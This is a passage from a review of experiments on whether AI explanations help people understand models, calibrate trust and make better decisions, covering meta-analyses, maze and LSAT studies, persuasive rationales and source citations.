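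With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven displays, with the largest gain, 0.53 points, for the circuit board. The gains were about the same among the 75 participants who passed every attention check. An earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o had similar results.

The increase in trust may have little to do with the display. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to finish by explaining how the display helps real users and to include any known improvements in accuracy. The circuit-board text therefore ended with the finding that such heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Reading that could increase a participant's trust in the prediction even if they understood nothing about the heat map.

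People whose perceived understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust, and this link accounted statistically for nearly all of the average increase in trust. Truss and colleagues suggest that the text may have helped people understand, or may have sounded logical enough to make them think they understood. They didn't test comprehension or reliance, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. They recommend that designers of high-stakes systems also check comprehension, error detection and reliance.

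*ContextualSHAP* (2025) also added text to SHAP charts and measured only how understandable people found them. Its stated reason is that understanding is inherently subjective. That is hard to accept, because a refused loan applicant may feel certain that a raise would get her the loan and be wrong.

Ratings also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) built models that favoured features people find easy to understand. A model that predicts whether someone smokes used age and weight instead of serum creatinine, with no loss of accuracy. When 60 people compared explanations side by side, they picked the ones with familiar features as easier to understand in 67% of choices for the smoking model and 62% for a model of telephone customers. Another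 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The average differences were 0.08 and 1.03 points, and neither was significant.

In the one-at-a-time ratings, stable differences between people accounted for 80% of the remaining variation for the smoking model and 55% for the telephone model. Some people consistently give higher ratings than others. A bank that surveys one group of officers about its old display and another group about its new one could easily mistake differences between the officers for an improvement in the display.

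### What people read into an explanation

A user can understand everything in a display and still draw false conclusions from it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted the risk of chronic disease from health measurements such as glucose and body mass index. For each display, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The display gave enough information to judge one of the statements but not the other.

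For statements that could be judged from the displays, participants were right 85% of the time with a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary, 68% with a chart of each feature's overall importance, 53% with a counterfactual, and 50% with the model itself, shown as a formula or a decision tree. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

Participants did much worse on statements that the displays didn't give enough information to judge, where the right answer was always "cannot infer". Scores were highest with counterfactuals, at 39%, and significantly lower with the other three displays. The importance chart, for instance, showed how much the model used BMI and insulin overall, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the risk, and participants inferred a direction anyway. With the map and the counterfactual, they tended to assume that the features shown were the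 most important.

Some of these answers may come from prior knowledge rather than from misreading the chart. Many people know that a high BMI is linked to diabetes, so they could judge a statement about it to be true without looking at the chart. That would still be a mistake about the model, but a clearer chart wouldn't correct it.

Participants who scored well on what the displays contained were no better at recognising what the displays left out. With the importance chart and the full model, participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". Participants rated the map and the importance chart as the easiest displays to understand. They did understand these two best, but they were also worst at recognising what was missing from them.

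The same thing can happen with the refused loan. Suppose the applicant's income of $50,000 accounts for 10 of the 25 points by which her risk exceeds the average, and the bank writes that her income lowered her score. She concludes that earning more will get her the loan.

The attribution doesn't support this, because it only compares her with the average applicant. If the model treats all incomes between $40,000 and $60,000 alike, a raise to $55,000 won't change her predicted risk. A raise to $65,000 might reduce it from 45% to 42%, which is still above the bank's limit of 40%. And if the higher salary comes with a new job, her length of employment drops to zero, which may increase her predicted risk.

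The attribution describes only how the model used her income, but she may also conclude from the letter that people like her fail to repay because they earn too little. Income may only be correlated with something else that affects repayment, such as job security. A raise might then change the prediction without changing her chance of repaying.

In the preliminary results of *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people thought that Shapley explanations told them how to change an outcome, but in tests they couldn't predict the model's output after a feature changed.

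### Which explanations help, and whom

In the same study, counterfactuals helped people work out how to change an outcome, but didn't significantly improve their understanding of the decision. They also made people worse at generalising to other cases, perhaps by drawing attention to the few features that would need to change. Shapley explanations improved understanding of the decision. Transparent explanations, which show how the whole algorithm works, helped people both understand the decision and work out how to change the outcome, and were the best for generalising.

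A counterfactual therefore suits the applicant, who needs to know what to change, better than the officer, who needs to predict the model's behaviour across many files. For the officer, the strongest evidence favours showing the model itself, provided it is very simple, like the two-feature formula for apartments. Eight features were too many in that experiment. In Xuan and colleagues' study, participants had trouble with a decision tree that used only three, so even a small model can be hard to understand. For a complex model, a narrative is easier to understand than a SHAP chart, but these studies did not show that it helps people predict the next output.

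The benefit also depends on the reader. In Martens and colleagues' surveys, 80% of respondents from the general public said that narratives made them more confident in their understanding, compared with 39% of data scientists judging for their own use. Five of the 36 data scientists objected that the narratives made assumptions beyond the facts. In Truss and colleagues' experiment, people who rarely used explanation tools reported the largest gains. Both studies relied on participants' ratings for these results, but Xuan and colleagues used tests and found that people with more education scored higher on what the displays contained and what they left out.

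The kind of explanation can affect how closely users' self-ratings match their test scores. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that more confident participants did better on the test if they used SHAP, but confidence was unrelated to scores among those who used LIME. With both methods, scores rose significantly after participants saw counterfactuals and misclassified examples.

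## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

A loan officer may understand the bank's model well and still follow it when it is wrong. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers give people cases with known answers, such as past loans that borrowers did or didn't repay, and count how many they get right.

### Separating the explanation from the prediction

In the standard experiment, researchers randomly assign people to decide alone, with a model's prediction, or with the prediction and an explanation. Suppose officers get 60% of files right alone, 70% with the prediction, and 71% with the prediction and an explanation. The explanation's effect is the difference between the two groups that saw the prediction, which here is 1 point. A software vendor could truthfully say that officers who used its explained predictions were 11 points more accurate than officers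 who decided alone, but 10 of those points came from the prediction.

Some researchers instead have each person decide the same case three times: first unaided, then after seeing the prediction, and finally after seeing the explanation. This takes fewer participants, because differences in ability between groups can't distort the result. However, people have also had more time to think by the final decision, so a change at that stage may have nothing to do with the explanation.

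*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight earlier experiments in which explained predictions improved people's performance. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people with its help. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. Researchers call it synergy when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Synergy doesn't show that an explanation helped, and an explanation can improve decisions without producing synergy.

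### Pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. Every experiment used tasks with right and wrong answers and showed different displays to different people.

Because the tasks varied, Haag expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a gap of 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the average effect.

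| Prediction and explanation compared with | Participants | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval | Effect if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 points |
| Prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 points |

The second row shows the effect of the explanation, which is very small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who saw explanations would score higher about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

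Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, checking, for example, whether the researchers described how they assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The average effect was 0.05 (interval −0.04 to 0.14) in the 17 experiments with a low risk, 0.11 in the 12 that raised some concerns, and 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) in the four with a high risk. Without those four, the overall effect falls to 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. Haag found no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

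In most experiments, explanations made little difference, so the small average doesn't seem to hide many large effects in opposite directions. About half of the variation between results was more than chance would produce, but most of this excess came from five unusual results. When Haag removed them, the average hardly changed (0.10) and the remaining results were fairly consistent.

The kind of explanation didn't account for the exceptions. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, differences that could easily have arisen by chance. Haag searched for those three kinds, so the result provides little evidence about rationales from language models.

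*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis updated by software as new experiments appear, found that people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But these gains are measured against people working alone, so they include the benefit of the prediction. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways from those without. In the same data, the best predictor of whether AI helped people was whether it was better at the task than they were.

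### Learning afterwards who was right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments give explanations little chance to improve decisions. The typical participant judges 30 cases in one session and never finds out which answers were correct. An officer in that position might see that the model refuses many applicants for having changed jobs recently, but she can't find out that those refusals are often mistakes.

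Berger and colleagues reanalysed 74 studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled in 2024. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Berger and colleagues recorded which studies gave outcome feedback, which shows participants the correct answer after a case. They measured synergy with Hedges' g, the same standardised difference that Haag used. The table covers the results from studies with explanations. The credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the assumptions of the statistical model.

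| Outcome feedback | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

When people saw explanations but got no feedback, they and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair may have done better than either alone, though the interval includes zero. The estimated difference between these two conditions is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

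This fits the idea that people need feedback to learn when an explanation signals a mistake. But the score compares the person and AI together with whichever does better alone, not with a person who saw only the prediction, so a positive score could come entirely from the prediction. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those 10 may also have differed from the rest in their tasks or in how good the AI was. Berger and colleagues checked several such differences one at a time and found effects in the same direction, but they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

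In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one of the ten, participants saw the right answer after every case. They achieved synergy, but the explanations added nothing to it.

Learning this way would also be hard in lending, because a bank doesn't find out whether a borrower repays until months or years after the decision.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues wanted tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, so that blindly following the AI would not be the best strategy. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online jobs) to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

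The group without explanations saw the prediction and the AI's confidence in it, and the other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the display highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, the explanations were short arguments written by people, because the researchers found no software in 2021 that could produce reasonable ones.

On the beer reviews, participants scored 89% with the prediction and confidence, and 88% when the display also highlighted the words the prediction was based on. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over confidence alone on any task. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalysed the data, pooling all the groups that had AI help.

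| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% |
| LSAT questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% |

Explanations still had plenty of room to help. Participants would have done much better by taking the AI's answer whenever it was right and otherwise answering as unaided people would. They achieved only 38% of that possible gain on book reviews, 36% on beer reviews and 21% on the LSAT. On each of the 23 items the AI got wrong across the three tasks, people with AI help did worse than people without it.

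On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the predicted answer strengthened this trade-off. Participants did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that those mistakes were obvious to most people, who then learned to be more careful.

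Newer experiments with language models had similar but less symmetrical results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, overall accuracy was about the same with or without explanations, and much of the extra reliance on the AI seemed to be on wrong predictions.

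### Mazes with the route drawn in

In Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task, checking the explanation took about as much effort as answering the question. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people accept wrong answers because checking takes so much effort, and that they would check more often if it took less. They tested the idea in five studies with 731 online participants.

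Each participant had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. For some groups, the display also highlighted the AI's route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

In the first study, 340 people saw either the AI's suggestion alone or the suggestion with the highlighted route. On small and medium mazes, the route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, it reduced this overreliance, and accuracy rose. The route saves little work on small mazes, which are easy to solve without help, but on a large maze following it is much quicker than searching for the exit.

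The next study replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). These contained the same information, but participants had to trace each step themselves. They accepted more wrong exits with the directions than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation, so the directions neither made them more trusting nor helped them catch errors.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors as obvious as they could by turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong exit. That group is tiny, but the result suggests that people don't follow an AI they can see is wrong.

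In another study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher.

Participants in these studies got feedback only during a short training phase, so explanations can reduce overreliance without case-by-case feedback if people can check them directly. Such explanations are hard to find for other tasks. The researchers built the mazes so that every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw in its explanation, but a SHAP chart for a mistaken loan refusal may contain no flaw.

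### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen and colleagues tested rationales from language models on two very different tasks, RAVEN puzzles and LSAT questions. In a RAVEN puzzle, the solver sees a three-by-three grid of shapes with a panel missing and picks which of eight options completes the pattern. The LSAT questions had four answer choices.

In the first of three studies, 27 people answered each RAVEN puzzle without help, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a written rationale. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed with the prediction (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

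Despite the extra confidence, participants did not accept more of the AI's wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 27 people, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

The other two studies compared separate groups of 20 people. Each person worked through ten puzzles or questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six.

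| What participants saw | Accuracy on RAVEN puzzles | Accuracy on LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 24.6% | Not tested |
| Prediction alone | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and heat map | 55.0% | Not tested |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | Not tested | 55.5% |
| Prediction and probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and language model's rationale | 57.0% | 72.5% |

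On the visual puzzles, adding the rationale to the prediction raised participants' scores by 3.5 points, but they still scored slightly below the 60% they would have got by accepting every prediction. On the LSAT questions, it raised scores by 24 points, and the group shown both the prediction and the rationale was the only one to beat the AI's own 60%. That group's lead over each of the other groups was statistically significant.

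The first version of the paper, *The Persuasion Paradox*, claimed that fluent explanations generally make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably improving their accuracy. The revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, withdrew this general claim, which was always hard to reconcile with the LSAT result. In both studies that compared groups, the display rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust also had the highest accuracy, although the first version stated that people's ratings of a display are a poor guide to how well they perform with it.

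Part of the evidence for a paradox came from error recovery on the visual puzzles. Each group had 20 people, who each had four chances to correct a wrong prediction. People who saw the rationale corrected 13 of the 80 wrong predictions (16.2%), while people who saw probabilities corrected 30 (37.5%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = .055).

The two groups also had different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated rationales for its own predictions, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network designed for this kind of puzzle. Each display also had its own set of puzzles, so the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot in one group regardless of the display.

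The highest score on the visual puzzles, 69.5%, came from a rule that used no explanation. If DCNet gave its top option a probability more than 10 percentage points above its second option, the rule accepted the AI's answer. Otherwise it used the participant's. Cohen and colleagues calculated this score afterwards from the answers of the 20 people who had seen the probabilities, so nobody has yet worked under the rule. The rule depends on the AI's confidence being lower when it is wrong. The researchers didn't try it on the LSAT questions, where the language model's confidence was usually very high whether or not its answer was right.

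The LSAT comparison is cleaner, but its reported statistics appear to contain an error. Cohen and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all participants' scores and checks whether the ranks differ between groups. They report the same result (H = 22.30, effect size 0.254) for accuracy and error recovery. Accuracy covers all ten questions, while recovery covers only the four that the AI got wrong, so identical results are very unlikely and one was probably copied from the other.

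*The Persuasion Paradox* also repeats a statistic for the visual puzzles, giving H = 50.55 for both accuracy and recovery. The recovery test there has too many groups unless it includes the people who had no AI help, and they had no wrong predictions to correct. This suggests that the repeated figures belong to the accuracy tests. The separate comparisons between pairs of LSAT groups also support the accuracy result. But the difference in LSAT recovery, 38 of 80 errors corrected with the rationale and 22 of 80 with the prediction alone, should count as untested until the researchers publish the right statistic.

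Cohen and colleagues argue that the tasks differed because words suit a verbal problem, but readers have to translate them back into shapes to solve a visual one. The maze results support this, since written directions didn't help there either. But it can't be the whole answer, because the experts' explanations of the LSAT questions were also in words and raised accuracy by only 7 points.

Another possibility is that the explanations helped participants compare the options. The prompt told the language model, ChatGPT-5, to comment on every answer choice and say how each one related to the argument, so participants could read something about the correct choice even when the AI had picked another. Palod and colleagues tested similar two-sided explanations, which helped users judge answers better than the answer alone did. If this is why the explanations helped, a paragraph that defends only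 the AI's choice might not provide the same benefit.

### Responsibility for a wrong answer

People might also check less because an explanation makes the decision feel like the AI's. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* with 200 online participants. Each person judged whether 12 used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with a model's prediction. About half also saw a chart of SHAP values. Participants did not learn which of their answers were right.

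The model was originally 98% accurate, which left too few mistakes to study. Matschak and colleagues altered some of its input data to cause clear errors and selected cases so that it was right only half the time. Over the 12 cars, participants switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one about 1.0 times on average, and from a wrong answer to the model's correct one about 0.6 times.

After the last car, participants rated how clear the model's reasoning was, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. People who had seen SHAP charts found the reasoning clearer. Among people who gave the model the same competence rating and the same responsibility rating, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches. But people who found the reasoning clearer also tended to rate the model as more competent and more responsible, and both ratings were linked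 to more harmful switches. The second pattern outweighed the first, so greater clarity went with more harmful switches overall.

The two routes, through competence and through responsibility, were about equally strong (0.21 and 0.22 on the paper's scale). Neither predicted helpful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage people to hand over a decision without helping them see when they should.

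The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The researchers assigned only the SHAP charts at random. The rest of the evidence is a correlation between people's ratings and their behaviour, and people gave the ratings last. The switching could therefore explain the ratings, since someone who had switched to the model's answer several times might reasonably say afterwards that the model was responsible for the outcome.

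In the randomized part of the experiment, seeing the charts correlated only weakly with making harmful switches (0.105, not significant with 200 people) and helpful switches (0.039). So the study gives a plausible account of how explanations could lead people to check less, but it doesn't show that these charts made anyone's decisions worse.

### Small groups, lay participants and error-prone AI

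The groups in these experiments are often far too small to detect the average effect that Haag found, a standardised difference of 0.09. A study would need roughly 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 20 per group, as in Cohen and colleagues' comparisons, the difference would have to be about 0.9 for the same chance of detection. A small study that finds no benefit from explanations therefore rules out only a very large benefit.

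Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance in a small sample. The LSAT result is roughly 1.5 on the same scale, so far from the pooled average that it needs repeating with more people and more than ten questions. It is still the best reason to think that rationales from language models may differ from the highlighted words and bar charts of earlier experiments.

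Most participants were also members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. A loan officer knows more about her files than a crowdworker knows about used cars, so she is better equipped to check an explanation. She also has more at stake than a 50-cent bonus, and higher stakes reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. But she may have hundreds of files to get through, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to show how that workload would affect her attention.

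The most serious limitation of these experiments may be the AI's low accuracy. It was 50% for the used cars, 60% in Cohen and colleagues' comparisons and 65% on Bansal and colleagues' LSAT questions. Researchers set it this low to see how people respond to mistakes. Current systems make far fewer mistakes, and that difference can change which display is best.

Suppose the AI's accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, but people still accepted right predictions and corrected wrong ones at the same rates as in the RAVEN comparison.

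| Display | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions corrected | Accuracy with a 60% accurate AI | Accuracy with a 95% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 80.8% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 73.9% |

The order reverses once the AI is right more than about 72% of the time. So with a very accurate AI, a merely persuasive explanation could look successful in an experiment that measures only accuracy.

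But the rates would probably not stay the same. People who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them, and a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. Testing this directly takes a lot of participants' time. Each participant in Cohen and colleagues' study saw four wrong predictions in ten puzzles. To see that many, someone working with a 95% accurate AI would have to go through about 80 cases, and someone working with a 99% accurate one, about 400.

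## Experiments comparing ways to present an explanation

Adding an explanation has a small effect on average, but a bank that shows one still has to decide how to write it and when to show it. A written rationale can argue only for the prediction or also against it, sound neutral or persuasive, and come with or without sources. It can appear immediately, only after the officer has made her own decision, or only when she asks for it. Researchers have tested most of these choices, although some of the experiments are small.

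### Arguments for and against the answer

Palod and colleagues tested whether people judge an AI's answers better when they also see reasons against those answers. Each participant judged eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of each person's problems correctly, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged an answer as right or wrong.

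The five groups had 25 people each. Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy and its false trust, the share of the answers people accepted that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
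| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while traces and one-sided arguments merely persuaded them. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The trace tied with the two-sided explanation on accuracy. It also made people accept far more right answers without making them accept more wrong ones, whereas mere persuasion would have increased acceptance of both. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points, and it increased acceptance of right answers by about 14.

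People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown the two-sided explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the group with the two-sided explanation accepted only about seven fewer than the group with no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. The main text reports no significance tests.

As with Cohen and colleagues' displays, a more accurate AI would change the ranking. If the AI were right 95% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people would judge 74% of answers correctly with the trace and 67% with the two-sided explanation.

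Prior knowledge may also affect which format works better. Among participants who thought they could solve a problem given time, accuracy was 64.0% with arguments on both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 61.5% with arguments on both sides and 80.0% with the answer alone. These subgroups are tiny, but an argument against a correct answer could plausibly unsettle someone who already knew it.

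Traces may have helped partly by being confusing. Participants rated 43.5% of the traces they saw as unhelpful. They accepted 35.6% of the answers when they found the trace unhelpful and 86.7% when they found it helpful, but their judgments were correct more often in the unhelpful cases (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). A muddled trace may be a sign that the answer is wrong, and a fluent rationale written afterwards would hide that sign. Participants nevertheless liked the fluent rationales best. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments as helpful, compared with 72.4% of the two-sided ones.

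### Neutral and persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested the effect of tone. Its 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a paragraph explaining it. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a plain explanation for one group, a persuasive one for a second, and an extremely persuasive one for a third. The paragraphs were similar in length.

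Compared with showing the prediction alone, only neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often. The increase was smaller with persuasive wording and tapered off with extremely persuasive wording, perhaps because exaggerated language put people off. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and lower their accuracy, but neither happened.

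The extra reliance didn't raise accuracy, although the AI was right on about 70% of cases. Much of that reliance seemed to be on wrong predictions, though this finding comes from an unplanned analysis. Participants got the outcome feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend, but over 20 cases it wasn't enough to make the explanations useful.

People also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanation, even though the timer started only once the whole text was on the screen. Fewer people outperformed the AI with either persuasive version (about 23%) than with the neutral explanation or the prediction alone (about 31%), though the difference was not significant.

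### Steps, plans and subproblems

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six layouts for a model's reasoning. The researchers had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each layout and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then inserted one error into some solutions, such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicted the question.

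Fifty people, recruited in university classes, each checked one problem in all six layouts. The table shows how often they reported an error in a correct solution (a false alarm), how often they picked out the step with the planted error, and which layout they said they preferred overall.

| Layout | Preferred by | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
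| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

The plan was the most popular layout but one of the worst for finding errors. Plain steps were the best for finding errors and were also rated the easiest to understand. They tied with subproblems for second in popularity, and people located more than 90% of the errors in both layouts. Lim and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to how well a layout supports checking, which fits the result for the plan better than the results for plain steps and subproblems.

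Subproblems produced the most false alarms, although more participants chose them as the best layout for critical evaluation than chose any other. A false alarm makes the user waste time rechecking a correct answer. But each person checked each layout only once, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably about three false alarms.

The layouts also didn't contain the same mix of errors. For factual questions, the researchers could plant errors only in the subproblems and templates. Participants saw the same problem six times, so many had probably worked out the answer before they reached the last layout. Random ordering kept this from favouring any one layout, but a user who sees only one solution would find its mistakes harder to spot.

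### Sources, contradictions and specific evidence

Adding sources is the design choice with the clearest evidence that it can help users both when an AI's answer is right and when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions that most people get wrong, each with two possible answers. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Its answers appeared with or without a paragraph arguing for them, and with or without links to three web pages. Participants didn't learn which answers were right.

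| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Participants' accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58 s |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 64 s |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 79 s |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 82 s |

When people saw only the AI's answer, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the wrong answers matched what they already believed. Adding an explanation made them follow both right and wrong answers more often. Adding sources instead made them follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. When people saw both an explanation and sources, they followed wrong answers almost as often as when they saw only the answer.

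Participants clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. The links mattered partly because they led to real, mostly accurate pages, even when Theta's answer was wrong. Anyone who opened one could therefore find that it contradicted the answer. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots gave inaccurate or invented sources, which would not protect users from wrong answers in the same way.

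With sources, people spent about 30 seconds longer on questions that Theta got wrong, where checking was useful, and 11 seconds longer on those it got right. At the average of 21 extra seconds per file, a loan officer would spend 35 more minutes on 100 files.

Explanations made participants more satisfied, whether the answer was right or wrong. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well Theta had justified an explained answer at 5.52 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 65% to 28% when the answer was wrong.

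An explanation can still expose a mistake if it contradicts itself. Theta wrongly answered yes to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave the country's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions like this. People followed those answers less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions for users. But the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in ways that also made people doubt the answer.

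A rationale can also point to evidence the user already has, such as two missed payments that the officer can look up in the file. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave its final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

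In one case, one AI gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence. Another gave a different answer with only 80% confidence, but its explanation cited the wording of the question. The players trusted the citation and switched to that answer, which was correct.

The comparison wasn't randomized, so the systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways, or the questions may have been easier. People also seem drawn to quotation marks themselves. Their presence was one of the best predictors of which explanation a team would choose, but not of whether the AI was right. The only feature among the best predictors of both was how well the explanation was grounded in evidence. Gor and colleagues also had a researcher watch recordings of the teams' discussions. Teams gave an explanation as their reason for only 4.4% of decisions, and followed agreement between the two AIs far more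 often (54.8%).

### Length and stated confidence

A longer explanation can make an answer seem more reliable without helping people judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all far weaker than current ones.

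When people saw the models' usual explanations, they tended to overestimate how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants couldn't have known that the set was so hard.

The participants were also poor at telling which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would assign the right one a higher probability about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' confidence scores, which participants didn't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The scores therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

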